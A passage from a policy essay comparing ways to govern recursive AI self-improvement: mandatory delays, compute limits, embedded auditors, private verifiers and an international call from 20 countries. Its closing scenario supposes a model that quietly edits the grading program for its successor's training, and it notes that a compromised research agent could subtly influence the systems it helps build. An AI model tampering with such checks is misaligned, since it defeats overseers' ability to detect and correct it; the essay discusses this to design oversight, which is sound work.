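of its former level, a cut of a bit more than a third. The effect would be larger if AI does most of the labour, because AI researchers run on compute too. The limit also requires somebody to decide which experiments are about capability. Work on making a model follow instructions reliably can improve both its safety and its usefulness, so a company could relabel a good deal of research before it had to stop any.

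Enforcing a delay takes much less judgement, since an inspector only has to know when a model finished training and what it has done since. A delay also directly slows the loop in which one model helps to build the next. If a new model had to wait four months before doing research, a two-month development cycle would become a six-month one. In the earlier example from Burtsev's model, the most a gain could multiply in a year would fall from about 11 times to 2.25 times. Meanwhile, the company's researchers could keep working with the previous model, though they would lose some speed. That model would be six months older, so if the task horizon doubles every four months, its task horizon would be a little over a third of the newest model's.

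The Future of Life Institute campaigns for binding limits on AI. In *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), its policy director asks countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe. He credits the idea to Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief. He also objects in advance to any "liability shield" for companies that accept inspectors, because people harmed by a certified model could then lose their claim to damages.

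This proposal's main advantage is speed. Laws take years, but companies under pressure might make a few public commitments within weeks. However, the statement does not specify which work should stop. Companies could carry on as before if the limit covered only fully autonomous self-improvement, whereas a limit on every use of AI to improve AI would cover most of the code they now write, as well as automated checks that catch mistakes. A company could also accept a limit voluntarily and later drop it, as Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

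### A call from 20 countries

National limits do not bind developers in other countries. On 21 September, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for international action. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 names, including Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mark Carney of Canada and Anthony Albanese of Australia. The group wants companies to accept compulsory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments would coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. The group also asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses a capability threshold.

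The statement commits its signatories to very little, since its main verb is "explore". A day later, the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency. Without the United States and China, an institution could coordinate the markets of countries that mostly buy advanced AI. The Netherlands' signature may matter more than the country's size suggests, since ASML's chipmaking machines are Dutch, but the statement does not mention restricting them.

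If the United States and China did join, inspectors could find the large data centres, count the chips and measure the electricity. They would have more trouble telling whether the chips were being used to answer customers' questions or to train a successor. Brakel wants countries to invest in hardware that could verify this, and Chan's group wants governments to prepare such tools before an agreement exists. A better training method would be even harder to detect, because it can exist as a few pages of code and needs no new building. Koonin (2026), a fellow at the Hoover Institution, argues that verification makes enforcement fundamentally different for AI than for earlier agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses. He thinks domestic rules on how people use AI are broadly feasible, but that the usual regulatory approaches are weaker against development at the global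 frontier.

This is a good reason to base an international agreement on compute, which inspectors could count, but it does little to justify leaving domestic research unregulated. A regulator with staff on site can examine workloads and logs that satellites can't see.

### The case against regulating early

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2026, the American policy writer Dean Ball opposed imposing binding standards on AI companies. He conceded that no such standards existed for security or for testing AI systems that other AI systems had engineered, and that the public was relying on faith in the companies. But he thought officials would probably design the standards badly and might make current practice worse. He also expected better AI to change both what standards could achieve and what people wanted from them.

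Ball proposed checking that companies keep their own promises. Listed companies must publish accounts, and investors trust the figures because auditors check them. AI developers publish safety policies with no similar check. Within a day of one OpenAI release in February, a campaign group accused the company of breaking SB 53, and no trusted body could settle the matter. Ball wanted private verifiers under federal oversight, perhaps hired as a condition of insurance. He put the average cost of a company's financial audit at under 0.10% of revenue. For Anthropic, 0.10% would be about $68 million a year at its third-quarter revenue rate. METR's assessment took one person's work for about half a working year.

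Ball listed the ways this could fail: costs that keep out new companies, verifiers that become too friendly with the industry or lobby alongside it, and audits that become a formality. He also disclosed a small stake in a start-up that works on AI insurance. The history of accounting supports both his hope and his worry. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a public board to oversee auditors and banned them from selling many other services to the companies they audit. The auditing system Ball admires therefore depends on fairly heavy regulation.

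Accountants also have agreed principles to check against. AI verifiers have much less to work with. For example, American bank regulators' 2026 guidance on managing model risk leaves out generative AI and AI agents as too new, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Without an outside standard, a verifier can check only whether a company did what it said, so a company that promised very little would pass easily.

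Ball had joined OpenAI by November but was writing for himself when he responded to METR's study that month in *Iron Makes Iron*, published in Hyperdimensional. He distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps produce more and better versions of itself, from strong recursion, in which it autonomously plans and develops its successor. Weak recursion is ordinary. For example, smiths used iron tools to make more iron, and railways carried the materials for more railways. He sees ample evidence of weak recursion at AI companies and almost none of strong recursion, since people probably still specify most of the tasks.

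He therefore supports laws that keep people in practical control of AI development, and would require the largest companies to host embedded evaluators, disclose worrying incidents and undergo audits. He opposes banning the use of AI to improve AI. He argues that a ban would delay new medicines and materials, weaken the United States against its rivals and take away tools that companies use for safety, such as AI systems that monitor other AI systems.

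This argument is persuasive against a general ban but less convincing as a reason to think the danger is narrow. Iron can't deceive the smith, whereas a research agent has an insider's access to a company's code, data and models. Sarma and colleagues warn that someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence the systems it helps to build. Companies may also drift from weak to strong recursion without deciding to. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. If removing people removed all of that waiting, the sessions would run five times as fast, so companies have a reason to drop the approvals that remain. Ball's distinction between weak and strong recursion is useful to a regulator only if someone outside the company can tell when the company has moved from one to the other.

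Other writers want governments to prepare now and restrict later. *Radical Optionality* recommends that governments avoid overregulating in the short term while they gain the information and legal powers to regulate competently. Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, favour preparations that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. This seems right about reports and inspectors, which cost little and take time to establish. But legal powers take years to create, so a government that wants to keep its options open has to pass some laws before it knows whether it will need them.

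Chan's group supports intervention but warns that, if those laws are poorly designed, a power to slow research could let a government hold back every company except a favourite. A fixed delay for all frontier developers would be harder to abuse in this way than a minister's discretion to stop one of them.

### How the proposals compare

The table judges each proposal as its backers describe it and supposes that governments or companies carry it out in good faith.

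| Proposal | Information | Judgement | Authority | Time | Party facing consequences | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory reports and embedded auditors | Strong | Strong if the auditors are specialists | Strong for disclosure, little power to stop work | Early sight of problems | The company, if the law sets penalties | Strong if a public body employs the auditors |
| Embedded evaluators, as pledged | Strong for evaluators, weak for the public | Strong | None | Early sight of problems | The company's reputation | Weak, because access is voluntary |
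| Licensed private verifiers | Moderate | Strong | A court could block a release | Weak between reports | Developer and verifier | Weak if developers choose |
| Capability thresholds | Weak without other reporting | Difficult, because measures are disputed | Depends on what the threshold triggers | Good if set in advance | The company | Depends on who does the measuring |
| Compute limits and a delay | Moderate | Easy for a delay, hard for a compute limit | Strong | Strong | The company, if the law sets penalties | Good if a public body checks |
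| Immediate limits | Weak | Difficult without a definition | Weak if voluntary | Strong | Unclear | Depends on the government |
| International institution | Moderate among members | Could pool expertise | None over countries that stay out | Slow to set up | States before companies | Less exposed to any one company |

No proposal meets all six conditions. Compulsory reporting with publicly employed auditors does best on information and independence, while the delay does best on time because it begins automatically, without an official first having to prove that a model is dangerous. Together they meet most of the conditions, but a legislature would still have to add penalties large enough to deter violations.

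### The model that disappears, under both rules

In the earlier example, an American company uses model M internally for nine months to build its successor, N, then deletes M without releasing it. Suppose American law now requires the company to have publicly employed auditors on the inside and to wait four months before using a new model for AI research. M finishes training on 1 January.

The company's researchers keep using M's predecessor until 1 May. The auditors test M, read the company's report on how it plans to use M, and ask which checks M could alter. They may find that M could edit the program that grades N's practice answers, and may report this to the regulator in March, before M has changed anything. Under existing law, the state might get a confidential summary of risks after M had worked for three months.

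Each rule makes the other harder to evade. A company might start M's early research in February by calling it "evaluation", but auditors who can see the workloads would notice a test that seemed to be producing a training set. Without a delay, thousands of copies of M would already be at work while the auditors were examining it.

If the law only delays M until 1 May, M would start work then even if the auditors hadn't finished checking it. The Institute for Security and Technology found the same defect in the federal evaluation. The law could instead put the burden of proof on the company, by requiring it to show by that date that people will control the grading program and the other checks on N, but this would give the regulator something close to a veto.

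Suppose M starts work in May and quietly changes the grader in August. The auditors could easily miss this among hundreds of changes. But M's successor, N, would also have to wait four months before doing any research, and the auditors could use that time to look for inherited flaws. They would learn much more if the company still had M and its logs, so the law would need to forbid deleting a model until its successor had passed its own review. Neither Chan's group nor Lifland includes this requirement in their main recommendations. Storing one model and its records would cost a frontier developer very little.

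An official who became worried in M's fifth month of work would have better evidence than under today's law, but would still need the power to act on it. A legislature could grant that power by making M's permission to do research conditional. The regulator could then suspend the permission for a short, fixed period, and a court could review the decision. During a suspension, M would stop building N while people examined the grader, but the company could keep using M for everything else.
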